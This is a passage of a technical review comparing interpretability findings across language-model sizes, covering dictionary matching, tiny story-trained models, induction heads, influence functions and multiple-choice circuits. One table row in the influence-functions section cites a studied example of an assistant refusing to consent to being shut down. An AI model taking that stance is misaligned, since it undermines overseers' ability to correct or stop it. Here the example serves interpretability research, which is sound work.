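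The baseline for matching latents across models should use mismatched pairs. A simple version compares the small model's activations on one document with the large model's activations on another, then repeats the whole search for best matches. Pairing each latent with one random latent would make the baseline too low, because the real search chose the best of thousands. A second control can pair latents with similar firing rates. Latents that respond to a single token, such as "the", will match between almost any two models, so the results should report them in a separate row.

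One-to-one matching also penalizes feature splitting. If the small model's dictionary has one latent for names and the larger model's has three (first names, surnames and nicknames), at least two of the three will count as new. The paper on when two latents are the same feature argues for comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as individual latents. It also cites a study that matched latents across widths and found no canonical set of units.

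A match above the baseline can still be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues show a pair of latents with similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one responds to medical terms and the other to mathematics and code. In another pair, with similarity above 0.8, both latents respond to comparative adjectives.

### How much two seeds disagree

Earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different latents. This variation limits every comparison between model sizes.

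*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries across seeds, models, layers, widths and types. Latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others were mostly rare and tied to surface forms. Individually they had little effect, but as a group they occupied similar regions of activation space in every seed. Claims about frequent latents with measurable effects are therefore safer than claims about rare ones, for which it may be better to compare the regions.

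Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data, so their recovery rates are not seed baselines. Two of the three example pairs in their paper have the same latent number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the dictionaries probably shared starting weights. Dictionaries trained from independent seeds might agree even less.

The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 provide a direct baseline for disagreement between seeds, but only at one combination of width and L0. For other combinations, a researcher has to train more dictionaries or assume that the disagreement is similar, an assumption that is doubtful for wide dictionaries with many rare latents.

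*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) separates the effects of model size and dictionary width by testing every combination of the two. It compared a new encoder, which scores activations by angle, with the usual one on Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, using expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16 and three seeds per combination. The average gain from the new encoder was 5.3 per cent at 1.7B, 11.7 per cent at 4B and 9.2 per cent at 8B. Across the expansion factors it was 9.4, 8.9 and 7.9 per cent, a range within the variation between seeds. The researchers had previously thought that width drove the gain, but after these results they attributed it to model size instead. The gain did not rise steadily with size, so the result doesn't support extrapolation to larger models.

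### A procedure for comparing sizes

On Gemma Scope 2, a comparison could go as follows.

1. **Choose layers by relative depth.** Start with the four layers of each model that have the finer grid of settings. Check a finding at neighbouring layers too, since a feature may form slightly earlier or later in a larger model, although only the 16K and 256K widths are available there.

2. **Run the same text through every size.** Use enough tokens for rare latents to fire at least ten times, and leave out the first token of each sequence.

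3. **Run the whole grid.** With four widths and three L0 targets, each layer has 12 residual-stream dictionaries, or 240 across four layers and five sizes. Take the exact L0 from each dictionary's configuration file, because the labels "small", "medium" and "large" cover ranges, such as 60 to 150. Then compare the sizes at equal width, equal expansion factor, equal explained variance and equal rise in loss.

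4. **Measure the seed disagreement at both sizes.** Match the extra seeds with the same method as the models. A larger model's dictionary may be less reproducible than a small one's, so one seed baseline can't serve for both.

5. **Put the cross-size match on a common scale.** One way is

   share of attainable agreement = (cross-size − mismatched) / (between seeds − mismatched)

For example, suppose the median correlation is 0.40 between the 1B and 27B dictionaries, 0.10 for mismatched pairs and 0.60 between two seeds of one model. The share is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60, so the two sizes agree clearly less than two seeds do. If the correlation between seeds is only 0.45, the share rises to 0.86, and most of the apparent difference between sizes is seed disagreement.

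6. **Keep a claim only if it holds across the grid and exceeds the seed disagreement.** Decide beforehand what counts as holding, or some corner of a 240-dictionary grid will support almost any trend.

A claim that a feature is absent needs more evidence than a claim that it is present. One good latent in one dictionary, confirmed by ablation, shows that the 27B model represents legal Latin. To claim that the 1B model does not, a researcher has to search dictionaries at every width up to 1M and every L0 without finding such a latent, and then train a linear probe on labelled examples, because the probe doesn't depend on any dictionary. The probe is also needed because Gemma Scope 2 penalised frequent latents, which eliminated those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. A feature active on a third of all tokens could therefore be missing from every dictionary in the release.

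Few studies have the compute to test every combination of width and L0 at every model size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compared three sizes using 16K dictionaries with an L0 of 10 to 20, and varied the width and L0 only at 27B. That was a sensible choice because the 27B dictionary, with an expansion factor of 3.0, is the most likely to merge features, and the main result held there. Because the check did not cover the smaller sizes, it better supports a claim that all three sizes show the same pattern than a claim that the pattern changes with size.

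## TinyStories and other tiny models trained on synthetic text

Testing every dictionary setting would take little compute on a model with a few million parameters, but models this small can do very little after training on ordinary web text. Eldan and Li (2023) report in *TinyStories* that even models of about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. They asked whether English itself is too complex for small models or whether the usual training text covers too much. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn grammar and store facts about thousands of subjects in the same few parameters. Eldan and Li therefore used English training text with a narrower range of content.

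### Stories from 1,500 words

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 words that a three- or four-year-old would know. For each story, they picked a verb, a noun and an adjective at random, along with features such as dialogue or a plot twist, and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a few simple paragraphs using them. In one prompt, they specified the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and a bad ending. The random words add variety, because a model simply asked for children's stories keeps writing much the same one.

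Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 marked the completions out of ten. The sizes in the table are approximate.

| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1M | 8 | 64 | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| TinyStories, 2.5M | 8 | 128 | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories, 8.3M | 8 | 256 | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
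| TinyStories, 28M | 8 | 512 | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| TinyStories, 21M | 1 | 1,024 | 7.77 | 6.36 | 7.47 |
| GPT-2 small, 125M | 12 | 768 | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 large, 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | | | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

A 2.5M-parameter story model outscored a GPT-2 model 300 times its size. The test favours the story models, though, since every opening is a children's story, and GPT-4, the grader, may also give higher scores to prose like its own. Comparisons among the story models are more reliable. Consistency with the opening rose sharply when the hidden size went from 64 to 128, while grammar improved more gradually. Depth mattered more for following instructions. On a variant of the dataset that puts instructions before each story, the 2.5M model with eight layers scored 6.87, while the 21M model with one layer scored 6.09.

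Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the models' completions never occur in the training stories, so the models were not simply copying text. However, Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reuse whole plots with new details.

However, fluent output is weak evidence that a model has interesting internal mechanisms. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) studied transformers in which only the embedding and unembedding matrices were trained, while the attention heads and MLPs kept their random initial values. After training on TinyStories, these models wrote stories that were less coherent than those of fully trained models but still largely grammatical and on topic. Researchers should therefore check that a tiny model's layers contribute to its fluency before looking for a grammar circuit.

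### What the successors changed

Many researchers credited the childlike language for these results. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested that idea by having Llama 3.1 8B write two sets of stories from the same template, one for children and one with the vocabulary of a graduate-school entrance exam. They trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on each set and on web text. Models trained on the difficult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on the easy ones, and reached that level sooner in training. Models trained on web text about as hard to read as the difficult stories did much worse.

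The number of distinct word sequences in the text was the better predictor, and it was far lower in all the machine-written sets. The gain was also narrow, since a model trained on the difficult stories did poorly on openings from the children's set, and vice versa.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that 59 per cent of TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". To get more variety, they generated SimpleStories, a set of about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. They controlled the part of speech and initial letter of each story's first word, and labelled each story with the theme, topic, style and narrative feature they had asked for. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories occurs in only 7.5 per cent of the stories.

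Finke and colleagues' models outscored TinyStories-33M on all four grades, which seems to conflict with Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's finding that less varied text is easier to learn. The tokenizer probably explains much of the difference. Finke and colleagues used a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257, and that change alone raised the coherence of their largest model by 26.7 points out of 100. They did not train a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so the effect of the stories themselves is unclear.

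These projects released multiple model sizes more often than checkpoints or multiple seeds. SimpleStories has five sizes from 1.25M to 35M parameters, but Finke and colleagues describe no checkpoints or repeated runs. Delphi-suite offers eight story models from 0.1M to 12.8M parameters, each twice the size of the last. They use the Mamba architecture, which has no attention heads, so they can't be used to track a head across sizes.

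The 35 models trained on TinyStories in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) are the set closest to a controlled suite. They share a seed and a data order, and each has a checkpoint at every tenth of training. But they all have five layers and a hidden size of 256, and differ in the width of their MLPs and how many neurons may be active at once.

### Are the neurons of tiny models readable?

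Eldan and Li suggested that small story models are easier to interpret than large ones. In a 1M-parameter model, they took the first two neurons of the second-to-last layer and listed the words that activated each one most. One neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to actions. The neuron with the highest activation in the model responded where a story introduced its main character. They also listed the top words for two neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web text, and could see no clear role for either.

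This repeats the analysis on a larger model trained on natural text, and the neurons shown from that model were not similarly readable. It is thin evidence about the effect of size, and Eldan and Li call it preliminary. They showed four neurons from one model and two from the other. The GPT-2 XL neurons are about a quarter of the way through the network, not near the end. Both models were tested on the same kind of text, 20 children's stories, which resembles all of the small model's training data but only a small part of GPT-2 XL's.

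Korznikov and colleagues measured the same property more systematically. In their test, a language model describes a neuron from the text that activates it most, then uses the description to guess which of 20 new passages activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary TinyStories model, with MLPs four times as wide as the hidden state, averaged only 0.605 over 100 neurons. So small size and simple text alone do not make neurons easy to interpret. The striking examples in the earlier work may have been lucky finds, or the words that activated them most may have made them look more specific than they were.

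Restricting activity helped much more. In the sparse models, each MLP computes

MLP(*x*) = *V*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(ReLU(*V*ᵢₙ*x*))

where TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With 8,192 neurons per layer and *K* = 8, the readability score was 0.866. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability of the expected word, with a median of 12. Limiting activity also cost little accuracy. If *M* is the width of the MLP as a multiple of the hidden size, the loss roughly followed

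*L* = 1.696 · *M*^−0.038 · *K*^−0.015

so cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raised the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide would make up for it. Whether the same trade holds for larger models on natural text is untested.

### Dictionaries tested against a known answer

In a sparse model of this kind, each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known directions, one per active neuron. SAEs are built on the assumption that their data has exactly this structure, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether a dictionary finds the true directions. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on layer 2, both with the correct width and number of active latents, then matched each true direction to the closest learned one.

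The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher with other values of *K* and other sparsity rules, over three seeds each. The SAE's score is troubling for comparisons between model sizes, because the SAE did not learn the right latents even with the correct width and sparsity, which no researcher knows for Gemma or Qwen.

The transcoder's lead may not carry over so well to ordinary models. The true units in this test are neurons, and a transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates, so a latent that merely copies one neuron scores well. In an ordinary model, whose neurons mix several meanings, such a latent would be a poor result.

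Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, which were often unrelated in meaning. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This fits the idea that neurons take on mixed meanings when a network has fewer neurons than things to represent. It also suggests that a small model's neurons could be harder to interpret than a large model's if both learned the same text.

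### Not a smaller Pythia

A 1M-parameter story model differs from the Pythia models (70M, 160M and so on) in much more than size, so placing it below them would not form a consistent size series.

| | Pythia-70M | TinyStories-33M | SimpleStories-35M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The Pile: web pages, books, code | Children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Short stories by GPT-4o-mini |
| Total parameters | 70M | 68M | 35M |
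| Layers | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Hidden size | 512 | 768 | 512 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | About 50,000 | About 50,000 | 4,096 |

Despite its name, TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in total, according to Finke and colleagues, so it is about the same size as Pythia-70M.

Patterns in the training text are directly visible in the weights. Finke and colleagues trained two one-layer models of 8 million parameters, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, using a type of MLP whose weights show which tokens each token promotes. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start-of-text marker to "once", and 6 to 10 per cent of the 10,000 strongest links involved stray characters, probably left by encoding errors in the dataset. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all the strongest links joined pieces of a single word, such as "ripp" and "led". The models were the same size and type,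 so these differences come from the text and are not evidence about the effects of scale.

Comparing induction heads across the two families could also mislead, because repetitive training text strengthens them. A 10M-parameter model trained on stories that repeat their phrases could have stronger induction heads than Pythia-70M, and a plot of both families would then show induction heads weakening with size.

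The effect of changing the training corpus depends on how different the new corpus is. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* found similar patterns of learning on the Pile and on OpenWebText, but both are broad collections of human writing. Machine-written fiction with a vocabulary of a few thousand words differs from them much more than they differ from each other.

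The alternative is to shrink the model and keep the data, as EleutherAI did with Pythia-14M and 31M. These models extend the series with the same text and tokenizer as the larger sizes, and PolyPythias adds runs with different random seeds. However, their small size limits their ability. Pythia-14M has a hidden size of 128 and two vocabulary tables of about 50,000 tokens each, which take up roughly 12.9 million of its 14 million parameters. That leaves little more than a million for the layers that do the computing, which must handle code, legal text and everything else in the Pile. The story models can't handle text outside their stories, lack most facts, and can't be treated as smaller members of the same series as the larger models.

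The two choices help with different questions, and a grid of model sizes and training texts would help with both. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained the same range of sizes on stories and on web text, which separates the effect of size from that of data, but they examined only the models' output. Running the same circuit search on every model in such a grid would show which changes in a circuit depend on the training text and which depend on model size.

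### What tiny models are good for

Some analyses are possible only in models this small. SimpleStories-1.25M has four layers of four heads, so a researcher could test all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of heads switched on or off. This would show whether one head backs up another, which researchers can only guess at when they remove one head at a time. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, too many for any computer to test every combination.

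Retraining also takes little compute. Each SimpleStories model trains in at most 12 hours on one GPU, so ten seeds at all five sizes would need no more than 600 GPU-hours. Repeated training runs can change a conclusion even in very small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four runs of one small model and found the same broad structure in all of them, but two runs went through a stage of development that the other two skipped. Trott points out that developers build most available models for commercial or narrow research purposes, not to sample the range of possible models. Retraining small models is the easiest way to start sampling that range.

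Synthetic text can also come with labels. Finke and colleagues chose each story's theme and style, so researchers can train a probe for "betrayal" without human labelling. Some labels are wrong because the model that wrote the stories did not always follow the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini tried to recover the labels from the finished stories, it got 49 per cent of topics right but only 14.5 per cent of styles.

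Finally, researchers can find a method's flaws on a small model before paying to run it on a large one. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces so that only a few matter on any input, developed this way. Earlier versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a new version to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. The general approach carried over, but with a stricter test. The earlier method checked its pieces by removing unneeded ones at random, whereas the new one looks for the removals that do the most damage. The paper also found attention behaviour, such as looking back at the previous token, spread across several heads.

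Their model has the same depth as TinyStories-33M and almost the same number of parameters, so decomposing both would be a fairly clean test of how the change in training text affects a model's mechanisms.

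## Size-graded families kept inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The largest models in published size comparisons belong to families that only their developers can run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train series of models for their own research, and their staff have published a handful of studies that use several sizes. Outsiders can't load the weights, so they depend on the papers for every detail.

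### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training to find out when induction heads form. Most of the models have one to six layers. The other six are "full-scale" models that Anthropic also used for other projects, and the largest is a thousand times the size of the smallest.

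| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Layers | Hidden size | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13M | 4 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 42M | 6 | 768 | 12 | 64 |
| 200M | 10 | 1,280 | 20 | 64 |
| 810M | 16 | 2,048 | 32 | 64 |
| 2.7B | 24 | 3,072 | 48 | 64 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 |

The six models trained on the same text in the same order, so they come close to a controlled suite. Their depth also rises steadily with size, unlike Pythia's. Anthropic trained each model only once.

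The researchers measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the drop was below 0.15 nats. It jumped to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. A drop of 0.4 nats makes the right token roughly 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer.

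One-layer models lack induction heads because these heads need information about the token before the one they attend to, and normally a head in an earlier layer supplies it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by changing the key at position *j* to

key = σ(α) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

where training sets α and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning jumped in a one-layer model too, and it jumped earlier than usual in a two-layer model. Removing induction heads from small models also sharply reduced in-context learning. Together these experiments are good evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models.

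The team had no ablations for the full-scale models and describes its evidence there as mainly correlational. Larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms that combine several layers may form in the same window. Above some size, those mechanisms could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

The agreement in timing is also coarse, because the full-scale snapshots fall at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time. Step 2,048 comes at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next snapshot is at 4.3 billion in the four smaller models and later in the two largest. A model whose heads formed at 2.2 billion tokens would therefore look the same in the snapshots as one whose heads formed at 4.2 billion.

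Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form at a similar point in the training of Pythia, which has a different developer and different training text. The timing is the clearest result from a private family that researchers have repeated on open models. Pythia's checkpoints are similarly sparse in this range, so the repetition does not narrow the estimate. Learning-rate warmup may also have influenced the timing in both families. Warmup ended after 1.5 billion tokens in Anthropic's small models, where induction heads formed between 1 and 3 billion, and after about 3 billion in Pythia.

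The similar timing could also be due to batch size and context length, which mattered more than model size in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's full-scale models all have the same context length and processed the same number of tokens per step up to step 2,048.

The in-context learning gain was also nearly constant, at about 0.4 nats, from a two-layer model to the 13B model. Most of the larger models' advantage over smaller ones appeared within the first ten tokens of a passage. The constant gain does not show that the mechanism stayed the same, because lowering the loss by 0.4 nats is probably harder for a model whose loss is already low.

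In the 13B model, some heads that copy repeated random tokens also behaved in more abstract ways. One attended to the matching words in earlier English and French versions of a German sentence. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number stands for a month followed by a fruit, gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples suggest that one type of head can have broader uses in a large model, but the paper shows only a few and does not measure how common they are.

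### Influential training text at four sizes

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if its training set contained an extra copy of a particular passage. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to four Anthropic models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. If *f* is the log-probability of a reply and *L*(*z*) is the loss on a training passage *z*,

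influence of *z* on the reply = −∇*f* · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here −∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which training on *z* would move the parameters, and ∇*f* measures how the reply's probability changes as the parameters move. The matrix *G* describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters can move in each direction without disturbing the model's other predictions. The constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A positive influence means that another copy of *z* would make the reply more likely.

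*G* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to store for a 52B model. Grosse and colleagues approximated it one layer at a time and included only the MLPs. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, because computing a gradient for all of it would take as much compute as pretraining.

In the smallest model, influential passages often shared only words with the prompt or reply. In the largest, they more often shared the subject or the type of reasoning. The table describes examples from the paper.

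| Prompt and reply | Influential text, 810M | Influential text, 52B |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to consent to being shut down | Passages about Anglican bishops and a coalition government, both containing "existing" | A scene in which the computer Hal is sad to part from a spaceship's crew |
| A sum about selling hair clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator | A calculation of the average number of friends |
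| Binary search with disguised variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | A binary search in Java |
| A joke reply naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | News about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satire about local politics |
| Inflation is measured with the Consumer Price Index | An economics text naming the index | An economics text naming the index |

The last row shows that the trend doesn't apply to every prompt. For simple facts, even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the answer.

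The researchers also took the ten most influential English passages for two prompts at each model size and translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated prompts in the 810M model, and their influence grew gradually with model size.

These results fit the view that larger models connect texts by meaning, but many of the replies came from an assistant built on a larger model than any of the four. The 810M model might never write such replies, so its influence scores may partly reflect how it adjusts to unlikely text. The examples were also selected, and in two cases the paper shows the second or third most influential passage for the 52B model.

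Generalization was also limited, because passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Reversing the order reduced the influence to near zero. Grosse and colleagues note that the method probably misses large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of circuits. It therefore complements the induction-head study but can't show when such heads form.

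Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models' stated preferences and other behaviours change with size and fine-tuning. Influence functions can help investigate which training text contributes to such changes. Pythia and OLMo 2 would suit a repeat of this analysis because their training text is public, whereas outsiders can't search Anthropic's.

### Small-model tools on a 70-billion-parameter model

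*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tested whether methods that worked on GPT-2 small would work on Chinchilla, a private model family. It compared the 1B, 7B and 70B models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options labelled A to D. When they had to answer with the letter, the 1B and 7B scored 25 and 26 per cent, no better than guessing, while the 70B scored 68. When the researchers scored the text of each answer, the 7B rose to 32 per cent.

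To test the ability to pick a letter separately from knowledge, they also asked the models which option matched a given word, such as "concent". Only the 70B model picked the right letter more often than chance, though the smaller models did answer with one of the four letters.

The 70B model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed them down as follows:

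1. Multiply each component's output by the unembedding matrix and divide by the normalization factor, which gives the component's direct effect on the logits.
2. Subtract the average effect on the four letters. If a head adds 3, 1, 0 and 0 to A, B, C and D, its net effect on A is 2.
3. Keep the components with the largest net effects on the right letter.
4. Patch the selected components, one at a time and then all together.

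The first step needs only one run per prompt, however many components the model has. In the search, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80 per cent of the summed positive direct effect, and patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. These are less than 1 per cent of the model's components, but they form only the end of the circuit.

The heads' attention patterns fell into four rough groups, and the "correct letter" heads were the most informative. Earlier heads gather information from the text of the right answer, and a "correct letter" head then attends to that answer's label and copies it to the output. The standard tools of logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching therefore worked at 70B parameters.

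The researchers had less success explaining what information the heads use. They could compress each correct-letter head's queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, and they suspected that these dimensions encoded an item's position in a list. This explanation was incomplete, because the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random letters replaced A to D. Even the full model did badly when the labels were numbers.

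Two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched, and the team had no satisfying explanation. Later parts of the network may have compensated, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

The study is good evidence that the tools transfer to a larger model, but it can't show whether the circuit does, because the two smaller models can't do the task. It suggests that the ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard. The newer Gemma 4 E4B does well on a harder multiple-choice test despite its small size, which supports this explanation. Researchers could therefore look for correct-letter heads in several sizes of an open family in which every model can do the task.

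### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic sells. Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLPs with sparse latents and maps how the active ones affect each other and the output.

When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic reports that this shared circuitry grows with scale, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does.

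This agrees with the translation results of Grosse and colleagues, who used a different method. But two models can't establish a trend, and a production model may differ from a smaller one in its mix of languages as well as its size. Dictionary settings could also affect the share, since a narrow dictionary might merge the French and English versions of a concept.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries by measuring the shared proportion at all five sizes of Gemma 3, using several dictionary widths.

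### Weak supervisors in the GPT-4 family

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a graded series differently. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also train the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. For each pair of sizes, the measure is

performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

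If a small model scores 60 per cent, a large model trained on its labels scores 70, and the same large model trained on correct labels scores 80, the large model has recovered half the gap. The series lets researchers vary the gap between supervisor and student, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The measure describes performance and doesn't show whether the large and small models use the same mechanism. OpenAI's main interpretability result across GPT-4 sizes is the dictionary scaling work of Gao and colleagues.

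### What outsiders can check

The private studies differ in what they disclose, and in how easily someone else could repeat them.

| Study | Sizes | Main obstacle to checking it | Open models for a similar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13M to 13B | Private weights and snapshots | Pythia, already used for the timing |
| Grosse and colleagues | 810M to 52B | Private training text | Pythia, OLMo 2 |
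| Lieberum and colleagues | 1B, 7B, 70B | Private weights | Gemma 4, Qwen3 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Private weights and dictionaries | Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-4 family, sizes undisclosed | Private weights | Any open family |

Private models are not always close to a company's products. Grosse and colleagues state that their four models are research models, distinct from those behind Claude. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest case of a production model in this group, but Anthropic has not published its parameter count.

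OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Both arguments are weaker for an old research series than for current frontier systems. Pythia-12B is about as large as the biggest model in the induction-head study and has been public since 2023, so releasing that study's models would probably add little risk, though it could reveal something about how Anthropic trains its models.

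Readers can't resolve errors or odd results without access to the models. In the induction-head paper, the table places the head that matches months and fruit in layer 8 of 40, while the text places it in layer 26. Anyone with the weights could settle this in minutes. Explaining the gap between direct and total effects in Chinchilla would take longer, but outsiders can't begin. By contrast, the Darmstadt team could test its doubts about head-level circuit comparisons on the same Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues had used.

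Even employees need help to do this work. Lieberum et al. thank two colleagues for helping them connect to DeepMind's models and for accommodating the changes that interpretability required. One member of the team also extensively redesigned its code to handle large models. A company could therefore find it hard to give outsiders the same access to a production system.

A company that won't release its largest models could still release the smallest models in a series, along with their snapshots. Outsiders could then check the methods and repeat the small-model results, while the company ran the same code on the larger models and published the scores for every attention head. The company could also train the small models with extra random seeds, which would show how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance.

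## What the suites share, where they differ, and how far results carry to frontier models

Anthropic's induction-head series has the same design as Pythia, but outsiders can't run it. Each public family lacks something else researchers would want. The table's MATH scores (on competition problems) come from Ettinger and colleagues, who compared finished assistants. Pythia has no comparable score, so its row gives the result on the harder ARC science questions. "Main releases" means Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope.

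| Family | Sizes | Same data | Same order | Pretraining checkpoints | Runs per size | Dictionaries | Strength of the best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleStories | 5, from 1.25M to 35M | Yes | Not stated | None described | 1 | None in the main releases | Short stories only |
| Pythia | 10, from 14M to 12B | Yes | Yes | 154 per run | 10 up to 410M, 1 above | From single studies | ARC 31.8% |
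| Anthropic's series | 6, from 13M to 13B | Yes | Yes | Private | 1 | None published | Not published |
| OLMo 2 | 4, from 1B to 32B | Same mix, partly repeated at 13B and 32B | Not stated | Yes | 1, with mid-training branches | From single studies | MATH 49.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Same mix | Not stated | Yes | 1 | None in the main releases | MATH 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 5, from 270M to 27B | Not public | Not public | None | 1 | All five sizes | MATH 87.4% |
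| Qwen3 | 8, from 0.6B to 235B | Yes, but private | Not public | None | 1 | Some sizes | MATH 95.4% (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3, from 8B to 405B | Not public | Not public | None | 1 | 8B only | Not in the comparison |

### Control against strength

Better-controlled families tend to have weaker models. Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of text, which left the largest with only 25 tokens per parameter. Ai2 tuned each OLMo 2 size and Google distilled its small Gemma models, which helps performance but makes sizes harder to compare.

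A model can be strong even when its data and checkpoints are public. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on MATH, although it trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3 falls short of Pythia mainly in its number of sizes and repeated runs, partly because of cost.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32B model cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took 47 of the 56 days. Training seven models on the same text, each half the size of the last, from 32B down to 0.5B, would take about twice the compute of the 32B model alone. At the same price, one pretraining run per size would cost at most $5 million, excluding failed runs and staff. The smallest model would train on 11,000 tokens per parameter, more than twice as many as Pythia-70M, so it might show the same late decline in accuracy.

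### The distance in training compute

A rough formula for the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and the backward pass that computes the gradients takes about twice as many operations. For Pythia-12B and Olmo 3 32B, this gives

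6 × (1.18 × 10¹⁰) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1 × 10²⁴

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI also estimated the Llama figure below, and the other figures come from the formula.

| Model | Operations | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|
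| Pythia-12B | 2.1 × 10²² | 23,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 470 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 220 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 70 |
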